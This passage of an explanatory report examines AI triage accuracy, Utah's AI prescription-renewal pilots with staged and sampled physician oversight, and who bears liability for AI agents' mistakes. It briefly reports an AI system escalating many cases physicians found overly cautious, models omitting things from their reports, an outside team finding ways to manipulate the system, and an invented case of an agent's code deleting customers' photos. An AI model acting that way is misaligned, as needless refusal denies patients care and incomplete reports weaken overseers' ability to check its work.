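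There were no safety stops in the 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors stepped in with remarks on three occasions. One asked further questions to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Without the supervisor, those patients would have relied on what AMIE told them until their appointment.

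The study also includes a small example of how existing triage can go wrong. Two people had to leave the study because what they wanted to discuss did not match the reason the clinic had recorded for their visit.

### Unsupervised use and the missing evidence

Evidence is scarcest for systems that act alone. The evaluation of Smart Triage reported shorter waits, but its published results do not include sensitivity or specificity. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, argue that this gap is general. In a review of 22 studies of AI triage, 19 used data from patients in emergency departments or hospitals. The other three concerned primary care (general practice) but relied on vignettes or interviews rather than data from real patients.

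The count applies only to that review. Alamoudi and colleagues also mention a model that sorted patients with respiratory symptoms in Icelandic clinics and one that improved specialist referrals in Brazil. But most such projects are small or cover a single kind of complaint, while online requests to English general practices rose from 2.7 million a month in October 2023 to 8.3 million two years later.

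Alamoudi and colleagues also complain that studies rarely report safety separately by age, ethnicity, language or income. An overall figure can hide poor performance in one group. Suppose that ten of a service's 100 emergencies involve patients who speak little English. If the system catches 89 of the other 90 but only six of those ten, its sensitivity is still 95%. They suggest setting limits in advance, such as a maximum gap of five percentage points in sensitivity between groups, and reviewing the system if it exceeds them. With so few emergencies in each group, one practice would need years of data to detect such a gap, so practices would have to pool their results.

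One can reply that existing triage also errs and delays care. The Hong Kong nurses missed one serious case in ten, and at many English practices a receptionist is the first person to hear about a symptom. A patient who gives up after an hour in a phone queue receives no rating, and no accuracy study counts that as a miss. If existing triage catches 90 of 100 emergencies and an AI system would catch 95, refusing the system out of caution would harm five patients.

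The reply is right that AI triage should have to beat current practice, not perfection, but it takes that comparison for granted. The nurses' 90% comes from a hospital where most of the patients followed up were seriously ill, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for a receptionist in general practice or for the software that takes over the receptionist's decisions. Waiting times alone also can't show whether faster access saves more patients than wrong ratings harm.

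Alamoudi and colleagues want trials that assign some practices to use AI triage and others to continue as before, then count delayed diagnoses, avoidable emergency visits and harm. Each group would need about 430 emergencies to distinguish reliably between a system that misses 10% of emergencies and one that misses 5%. If 1% of requests are emergencies, that means 43,000 requests per group, and somewhat more to allow for differences between practices. Trials of this size would be feasible, since Sutton Coldfield alone handled more than 20,000 requests in five months. It would be harder to follow up the patients whom the system rated as less urgent, which is necessary because the missed emergencies are among them.

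## What happens when a doctor no longer checks every decision?

Utah is running pilots in which AI systems issue prescriptions and physicians' oversight is due to loosen in stages. Doctronic's pilot, which has the most published results, uses AI to renew prescriptions. The system either completes a request or escalates it to a physician, and the state has published how often physicians agreed with that choice. The choice is similar to triage, but it isn't triage because nobody has to decide how urgently the patient needs care. The results are also only indirect evidence of what would happen without the checks, because they all come from the first stage, when a physician had to approve every renewal.

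### How Doctronic's system renews a prescription

The system can renew about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression. It renews them for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan, or renew injectables or controlled substances. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

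The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. Despite the title, it is the version the parties signed in October 2025. The patient first proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photo, then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network with prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case.

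Next, the system asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has any side effects, new illnesses, new allergies or new medicines. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or refers the patient to a physician. For example, a woman on the blood-pressure drug lisinopril might mention a dry cough that began after she started it. Cough is a known side effect, so the system should send her to a physician instead of renewing the drug for another 90 days. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can also refer it to a physician.

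Under the agreement, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself and a physician reads each one afterward. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of each month's renewals. Press accounts describe these stages differently. Becker's Hospital Review reports 250 reviews for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase. If the 10% figure were right, about 900 of those 1,000 patients would receive renewals that no physician had read.

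The agreement lists the rate at which physicians agree with the system as a benchmark, but it doesn't set a minimum rate for Doctronic. Another Utah pilot, which uses Legion's system to renew psychiatric drugs, does set minimums. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before review shrinks to a monthly sample.

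### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published a data sheet on Doctronic's first five months, which Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describe. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. A second physician reviewed that 9%, and at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Physicians judged 31% of the clinical escalations they reviewed to be overly cautious.

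The table converts these percentages into an imaginary 1,000 requests. It assumes that physicians reviewed every escalation.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| System recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| System recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| System escalated, physician agreed | 193 |
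| System escalated, physician found this overly cautious | 87 |

A physician had to approve every renewal, so the system's share of execution was zero. If its recommendations had taken effect without approval, its share would have been 72%, including the 22 renewals that neither physician accepted.

Neither article gives the number of real cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The first phase was meant to cover 250 patients, but it could include more than 250 cases because one patient may renew several drugs. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many patients come back almost immediately for a second prescription. Without the number of cases, nobody outside the pilot can tell how much of the 91% is due to chance.

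The 97% is also generous because the second physician saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the system, so a second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also read the 655 renewals that the first physician approved, and had wanted more information in 5% of them, both physicians would have accepted about 622 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 86%.

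The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, gives a more favorable reading. It reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the 9% is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors, because the second physician sided with the system in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. But the physicians based their judgments on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to find out that a patient had recently developed kidney disease, the physician might approve the renewal too, and the case would count as an agreement.

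Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the company benefits from a high agreement rate, though the physicians may still have been careful. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation. The evaluators could also test the reviewers by secretly including a few clearly wrong renewals, much as Anthropic tested coders with dangerous commands.

By Legion's standard, Doctronic would not qualify to leave the first phase, since both 91% and 97% fall short of 98%. The other 9% or 3% of renewals were not necessarily dangerous, because a physician who asks for a recent blood test may well approve the renewal once it arrives. About three months into the pilot, the state reported in an update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported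 a serious safety incident. It acknowledged having no robust evidence of benefits yet. An outside team that tried to manipulate the system had found vulnerabilities, although the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

The unnecessary escalations waste patients' time, and Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the system also approved just the 87 escalated requests that physicians considered safe, the share it approves would rise from 72% to about 81%. In practice, a less cautious system would probably also approve some of the 193 requests that it was right to escalate. The state says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious. Tuning would also make the first results less relevant, since they describe the more cautious version. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns, in an article that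 TechTarget cites, that companies may change a system significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

Doctronic has been slow to leave the first phase. In July 2026, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it started, and a November report by HealthDay (2026) doesn't mention a move to the second. Either the system had not yet served 250 patients, or the state wanted more evidence than the original plan called for. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

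### First prescriptions for acne

In Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, the system assesses the patient and chooses the treatment itself, whereas Doctronic's continues a treatment that a clinician chose. But Nolla's drugs are much milder than Doctronic's. Its system can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

In the pilot described in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients fill in a medical questionnaire and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The system scores the acne from clear to severe, then picks a treatment based on the score and the patient's medical history. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot is open only to adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have a weakened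 immune system, among others. Patients check in weekly, and those who don't improve go to one of Nolla's clinicians.

| Pilot | Review before each prescription | Review of each one afterward | Review of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals of about 190 drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion, renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly, at random |
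| Nolla, new prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month |

In Nolla's second stage, physicians review the prescriptions weekly, so a patient could use the wrong cream for several days before anyone reads the case. That delay is tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would be much less tolerable for a blood thinner, which Doctronic's system can renew. Nolla must report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours, along with how often physicians agree with the system.

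Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time. August AI's system would refill prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness would offer AI-supported pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that the three new pilots could eventually provide treatment without human review. HealthDay adds that August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Treating a certain number of patients would therefore not be enough by itself.

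### What a small trial can rule out

If Doctronic's system completed 250 renewals and no patient suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as about 1.2%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually find the highest plausible rate by setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p*, which gives roughly 3/*n*. At a rate of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would lead to about 120 cases of serious harm.

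| Cases without a serious event | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation treats each patient as one case and assumes that somebody would notice every serious event. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but a patient who is hospitalized may never tell the company. During the first phase, a physician can also stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the patient, so a clean record from that phase is evidence about the system and the physician together, but little evidence about the system alone. The disagreements are better evidence about the system alone because they show what it would have done if nobody had checked.

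Agreement rates from small trials are uncertain too. If physicians agreed with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Once physicians stopped checking every case, they would miss about 110 prescriptions they would have questioned in every 1,000 if the true rate were 89%, and about 20 if it were 98%. A system with a true rate of 90% would get agreement on at least 95 of 100 prescriptions in about one trial in 17.

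Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to KSL, and that its system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. With thousands of cases, chance would hardly affect the result, but the test cases may have been easier than those of the patients who sign up. Doctronic's early results also suggest caution. Its application cited a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, well above the 91% that the first reviewers gave its renewals. The two tasks differ, so the gap may not reflect a fall in performance, but the earlier figure did not predict the later one well.

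### What a sample can catch

Reviewing a random 10% of decisions works well for finding common mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 prescriptions contain the same fault, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one of them. But if only one is faulty, the sample has a 10% chance of including it, and the reviewer still has to recognize the fault.

With 1,000 prescriptions and one such error a month, each affecting a different patient, reviewers would need seven months to have a better than even chance of seeing one. If they sampled only 5%, the lower end of Doctronic's range, they would need 14 months, which is longer than the original agreement lasted.

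Reviewers can catch more of the serious errors without reading more cases if they choose some cases by risk and the rest at random. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding. Physicians with time for 100 reviews could read all 50 of those and 50 randomly chosen from the other 950. They would then see every error involving a blood thinner, but their chance of seeing any given error in the other renewals would fall from 10% to about 5%.

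Doctronic also plans to analyze escalated cases every quarter. This would show whether the system is too cautious, but it would leave out patients whose danger the system failed to detect, because their renewals would have been approved. A language model is also supposed to check every conversation. It could catch a case in which the patient mentioned bleeding and the system renewed the blood thinner anyway, but not one in which the patient never mentioned the bleeding.

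### The licensing board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They wrote that the board had learned of the pilot only once the system was live. They objected on medical grounds that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and interactions. Otherwise, they argued, patients could stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made the same argument in a May letter.

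The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, arguing that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It also objected to how the board had acted, because Utah's open-meetings law requires such recommendations to come from public meetings. The board met in public on May 21 and voted unanimously to ratify the letter, according to its minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

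The state's reply is a good argument against suspending the first phase, since that would also stop the collection of evidence about the system. It is a much weaker defense of the later phases, when most patients would receive renewals that no physician had read. The board's objection applies mainly to these later phases. To answer it, the state would have to show either that the system reassesses patients as well as a physician does, or that in practice physicians don't reassess patients at every renewal.

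The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes the second argument. It points out that in ordinary practice, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient's recent tests. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval in some circumstances, either for 30 days or for the quantity the patient last received. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

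These are fair comparisons, but they don't settle the dispute. An emergency refill covers a gap until the patient can reach a doctor, whereas Doctronic's system could renew a drug several times in a row without a visit, up to a limit set in the agreement. According to the memorandum itself, missing information matters most in the treatment of long-term conditions, which is what the pilot covers. As for the deaths, only some of the people who stop taking a drug do so because they can't renew it. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription, including its cost, and easier renewal would help with only part of that.

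The board has since gained some influence. The state formed a joint working group with it and asked it to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots. Nolla met with the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the review of Nolla's prescriptions. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will also monitor the wider program, which now includes the University of Utah's health system and Intermountain Health.

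### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic's system could renew a drug without seeing the patient's health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected from pharmacies, but it doesn't reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a doctor's notes. Suppose a doctor tells a man to stop taking a drug because his kidneys are failing, but nobody cancels the prescription. The pharmacy data may still list it as active. If he misunderstood the doctor and asks for a renewal, only his own answers could alert the system. Alan Smith, the board's chair, said at the May meeting that a patient may leave out part of their history, intentionally or not.

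The policy memorandum sets out three options. The strictest would allow a renewal only if Doctronic had obtained the patient's record from another provider or the patient had agreed to a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician. The middle option would require Doctronic to recommend one of these by the patient's second visit, but patients could decline both and give a reason. The third option is to make no changes.

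The state's AI office recommended the middle option because it worried that a strict rule would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. But these people could still have used the free appointment, which weakens the argument. The strict rule would have excluded only people who had no accessible record and also declined to talk to a clinician.

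The office also argued that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most. But the memorandum says kidney or liver tests are relevant for metformin and statins, and Doctronic's list includes both. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding safeguards for several other drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about bleeding and recent or planned procedures, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients would need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about 90 days, and reviews twice a year after that.

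For these drugs, the proposal comes close to the strict option that the office rejected for the rest. A physician would still see each patient at fixed intervals, which would preserve some oversight after routine checks of individual renewals ended. The state has since told the board that it strengthened the health-record requirements and removed one drug from the list, while HealthDay reports that it removed two. For most of the other drugs, a patient can still decline both the record check and the appointment.

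## Who answers for an agent's mistake?

In the last phase of Doctronic's pilot, physicians would read only 5% to 10% of renewals, but every renewal would carry a physician's name. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board but was speaking personally, asked in June 2026 who would be liable for a refill that caused harm. A full answer has to cover who must explain the mistake, who can lose a job or a license over it, and who pays for the damage. These may be three different people, and sometimes there is nobody in one of the roles.

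### Two invented cases

Suppose a company runs an app that stores people's photos. An agent writes a change that removes duplicate files, and a developer approves it after three minutes. It is her thirtieth approval that day. The new code wrongly treats pictures taken in quick succession as duplicates and deletes 40,000 photos belonging to 3,000 customers.

The company can ask the developer to explain, and she has the change, the test results and the agent's session log to work from. She could lose her job but not a license, because programmers in most countries don't need one. The company will probably compensate the customers first, then look for someone to share the cost.

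Suppose a 58-year-old man reports on a clinic's online form that his jaw aches and he feels unusually tired. A triage system rates his request as routine and books him an appointment for five days later. No clinician sees the request. Two days later he has a heart attack that permanently damages his heart.

The clinic can show what the patient typed and how the system rated it, but perhaps only the system's maker can explain the rating. A medical regulator could have disciplined a nurse who made the same mistake through carelessness, but here it could only examine the clinicians who chose the system or agreed to supervise it. The clinic, the maker and their insurers could each argue that one of the others should pay.

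### Signing for an agent's code

Anyone who submits AI-generated code to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, must take full responsibility for it, according to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. They must also review all of the code and make sure it complies with the project's license. An agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that contributors put on their changes, because that line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and only a human can legally make it. The policy shipped with version 7.0 of the kernel and asks contributors to credit AI tools in a separate "Assisted-by" line, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

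The documentation also requires an agent that looks for bugs to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, then write a fix, test it and state what it could not build or test. The agent must never send anything itself. These instructions address the kind of omission that OpenAI found in its models' reports, but they work only if the agent follows them.

Taking full responsibility for a kernel change mainly means having to explain it. Maintainers know whom to ask about a faulty change, and they can refuse that person's next one. But the contributor doesn't promise to pay for any damage. The kernel's license, version 2 of the GNU General Public License, disclaims warranties and liability for damages as far as the law allows. A hospital whose server crashed because of a bad kernel change would normally get no compensation from the person who signed it.

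Fedora, a Linux distribution, adopted a policy in 2025 that also holds contributors accountable for what they submit with AI help, but Gentoo, another distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. A ban avoids the question of responsibility only if contributors obey it, and maintainers can't easily check, because agents often leave no mark on the code they write.

Companies that use GitHub's coding agent get a similar rule by default. Someone other than the developer who assigned the task has to approve the change, so the company can ask at least two people about it. But if an AI reviewer's approval counts, or the change goes in without human review, that developer may be the only person the company can ask.

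These rules record who approved a change, but they don't determine who pays. Courts in most countries hold employers liable for careless mistakes their staff make at work, so the photo company would normally pay for its developer's error.

The company would probably recover little from the agent's vendor. Business terms for AI services commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output. They often exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, and cap the vendor's total liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. If the photo company pays $60,000 a year for its agents and the deletion costs it $500,000, such a cap would leave it with at least $440,000 of the loss. If the terms exclude lost data, it might recover nothing. Some vendors promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over generated code, but that promise doesn't cover losses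 caused by a bug.

### What an injured person can claim in the EU

The app's customers have no contract with the agent's vendor, and many would struggle to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for them to claim compensation. It holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault, and software, including AI, now counts as a product. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026.

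A claimant has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, describe three situations in which a court may presume part of this:

- The court may presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.
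- It may presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- It may presume either or both if proof remains excessively difficult even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

An app that deletes its users' photos has obviously malfunctioned, so the customers would have a strong case. The law covers property damage of any amount, physical and psychological harm, and the loss or corruption of data, except data used for professional purposes. A parent could claim for lost pictures of a child, but a wedding photographer would need another legal basis to claim for lost client files. The company could not use the law to recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim.

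Few family photos have a market price, so the amount of compensation may depend on whether national law covers distress. The Directive leaves that choice to each member state.

The company could not avoid these claims through its terms of service, because the Directive bars contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The Directive also covers defects that arise after the sale while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that updates its app every week can therefore be liable for defects that arise after a customer downloads it.

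The manufacturer in this case is the company that sells the app, even though an agent wrote the faulty code. The agent's vendor might also be liable, since the Directive covers makers of defective components, but this is less clear. The vendor could argue that it supplied a tool, like a hammer used to build a house, rather than a component. A customer could reply that the agent's code, unlike a hammer, becomes part of the finished product. No court can have ruled on this under the new law, because it doesn't yet apply to any product.

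The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who write it face less legal risk. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects. If a faulty kernel change made a home router overheat and start a fire, the homeowner would claim against the router's manufacturer rather than the person who contributed the change.

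The man with the heart attack would find it harder to prove a defect. The legal test is whether the product provides the safety people are entitled to expect. Suppose the system catches 95 of every 100 emergencies, while the nurses it replaced caught 90. Its maker can argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection from a system that does better than nurses. The man can argue that he was entitled to expect a question about chest pain when he reported an aching jaw.

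A court would therefore have to decide whether to judge the system's overall record or its handling of one patient. The man's case would be easier to prove if the system ran on fixed rules, because he could point to a question that the rules should have included. A language model may have no faulty rule to point to, only an error rate. He would also need to show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the damage to his heart, unless the court presumed that it would have.

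### How far member states have put the Directive into law

EU directives generally don't bind private companies until member states write them into national law. The deadline for this one is December 9, 2026, but by mid-August only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws to implement it, according to Freeman and colleagues. Eight more of the 27 member states had published bills: Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants will mostly have to rely on the older rules until its parliament acts.

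The Directive is meant to give all member states the same rules, but their laws and bills already differ on points that could decide a case about AI.

| Point of difference | National choices |
|---|---|
| Defense that science could not have revealed the defect when the product went on sale | Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden keep it, some with exceptions; Finland's bill has no such defense |
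| Pain, suffering and similar harm | Germany's bill allows compensation under general civil law |
| Distributors | Denmark's bill makes them liable unless they show that they were not negligent |
| Evidence | Denmark's courts could order a company to compile new documents from existing information; Finland's could only order it to present existing evidence |

The defense in the first row may matter most for AI. The maker of a triage system might argue that no available test could have revealed that one unusual wording would lead to the wrong rating. That argument could defeat the claim in Germany but not under Finland's bill. Rules on evidence matter nearly as much, because the explanation for a bad rating may be spread across logs that only the maker can put together.

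The Directive won't help patients in England, where most of the documented use of automated triage takes place. Northern Ireland does have to implement it, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out, so patients there could have a claim under it.

### What Utah's agreements waive

Utah's approach is based on professional licensing instead of product law. Without special permission, a company whose software authorized prescriptions could be accused of practicing medicine without a license. In its agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division promises not to act against the company for this. The promise covers only renewals of the listed drugs during the pilot, and it holds only if Doctronic follows the agreement.

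The agreement also protects some of Doctronic's clinicians. The division will not enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a clinician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The licensing standards for responsible clinicians have not changed, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls them "untouched", but the state has agreed not to enforce some of them against these prescribers.

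Read literally, the exemption could have the odd effect of protecting a physician who never reads a renewal but not one who reads it and carelessly approves it. The division could probably still discipline the careless physician, who has done more than lend a name. The protection makes sense if the state doesn't want to punish people for errors they had no chance to see, but it leaves nobody to discipline when the system makes a mistake alone. The medical board cannot change this, because it only advises the licensing division, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

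The state can still sanction the company. It can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary licensing rules apply again. In pilots like Nolla's, physicians must also resume full review immediately if a patient is severely injured.

Under the agreement, patients keep all their usual legal remedies against Doctronic, including the right to sue, and federal law and all privacy law still apply. If somebody brings a claim against the state agencies over the pilot, Doctronic must cover the agencies' losses. After the pilot ends, the company must also report any harm users suffered and any resulting lawsuits. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion's agreement as also waiving specific licensing enforcement but not liability.

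Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) finds that the agreements with Nolla, August AI and Expect Fitness also do not shield the companies or their clinicians from liability or change the professional standard of care, which is the level of skill a court expects of a competent clinician. An injured patient could therefore still accuse a physician of falling below that standard, even if the state had agreed not to discipline the physician for it.

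A right to sue is worth less if the company's terms deny responsibility. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system (Mello (2026), *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). Utah has since listed changes to those terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements to the pilot. Its AI office now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

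The office also says that companies must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or insure themselves. The agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025 has no such clause, only a general requirement to have adequate financial resources. Doctronic bought a policy anyway, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that the policy holds the AI system to the same standard as a physician. Self-insurance protects patients less, since a startup may not have enough money of its own to pay a claim for a serious injury.

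A patient who sues also needs evidence. Doctronic must log every decision its system makes, but the agreement exempts the system from the telehealth rule requiring providers to create medical records and make them available to patients. Other privacy laws may still give patients access. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that patients can face substantial barriers to getting the records they need to understand what happened, while AI vendors use contracts to give themselves broad protections. A rule that gave every injured patient the full log would address much of this concern at little cost.

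### Why a Nolla prescription carries a physician's name

Nolla's system can choose an acne cream and, in the pilot's later phases, send the prescription to a pharmacy before any physician reads it. The prescription still carries the name of a licensed physician who oversees the system, along with that physician's National Provider Identifier, a number that identifies US health professionals. According to Holland & Knight, the record also marks the prescription as AI-initiated, so a pharmacist can see both the physician's name and the AI's role.

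This is partly because a state cannot waive federal law, which requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner for many drugs. Utah holds that a physician issues every order, either by approving it directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the system. The name also gives the pharmacist someone to call. Each company must provide a direct line to a licensed professional on its staff.

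Another reason, according to Utah's AI office, is that the name puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order". This is true in a limited sense, since the physician can be asked to explain the protocol and an injured patient can name the physician in a lawsuit. But the physician may know nothing about the patient until something goes wrong. In the first phase, two physicians review each prescription, so the name reflects a decision about that prescription. By the final phase, the physician may have made only a decision about the protocol, months earlier.

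Doctors already delegate in a similar way. A nurse can give a flu vaccine under a doctor's standing order without the doctor seeing the patient. But the nurse is also licensed, and can be disciplined or lose that license for misapplying the order. This second layer of professional discipline is missing when an AI system misapplies a protocol.

Utah is now considering a general law on clinical AI. On November 24, 2026, its AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published a draft for the 2027 legislative session, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes. The draft distinguishes three kinds of system:

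- An assistive system suggests something, such as a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
- A directive system acts first, within the limits of a preapproved protocol, and a provider checks the action afterward.
- An integrated autonomous system can diagnose patients, treat them or write prescriptions with no meaningful review by a provider.

Under the draft, a review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has looked at the system's output for that particular patient before the patient receives it. A physician who wrote the protocol but never read the prescription would not meet that requirement. The draft would make the company answer as a provider and leave malpractice claims open. This would be clearer than relying on a physician's name, because the organization that built and ran the system could not present itself as just a software supplier.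 The draft has no bill number yet, and the office says it is "not set in stone".

### Medical device rules

Device regulators decide whether a product may go on sale and what its maker must prove first. In the United States, software that advises health professionals can be exempt from device regulation if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. A tool that helps a nurse judge how urgent a call is might qualify, but one that tells a patient to stay at home would not, because the exemption covers only software that supports professionals.

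The FDA has not said how it regards Utah's prescribing systems. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that the agency had taken no position on Doctronic's pilot and had called the matter outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, formerly the FDA's chief counsel, said the agency might leave the matter to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or eventually require the technology to comply. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said the state was handling its own part and leaving the rest to the FDA. A later federal decision could therefore still affect the pilots, and Utah's agreements could not override it.

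Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. The requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as under-triage can. Britain's device rules derive from older EU law and let manufacturers certify products in the lowest risk class themselves. NHS safety standards add separate duties for the maker of a health IT system and the organization that introduces it, and each needs a clinical safety officer. No equivalent requirements apply to the approver at the photo company.

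The EU's AI Act also divides duties between the providers of AI systems and the organizations that use them. It classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organizations that use them must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems and monitor how they work. A general practice's booking form may not count as an emergency triage system, even though it has to recognize emergencies. But the Act also classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment, so many such forms would probably be high-risk either way.

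The AI Act's duties on emergency triage were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. A breach of the AI Act or the device rules could help the man with the heart attack show that the system was defective, but neither would by itself determine who compensates him.

### Should the approver answer?

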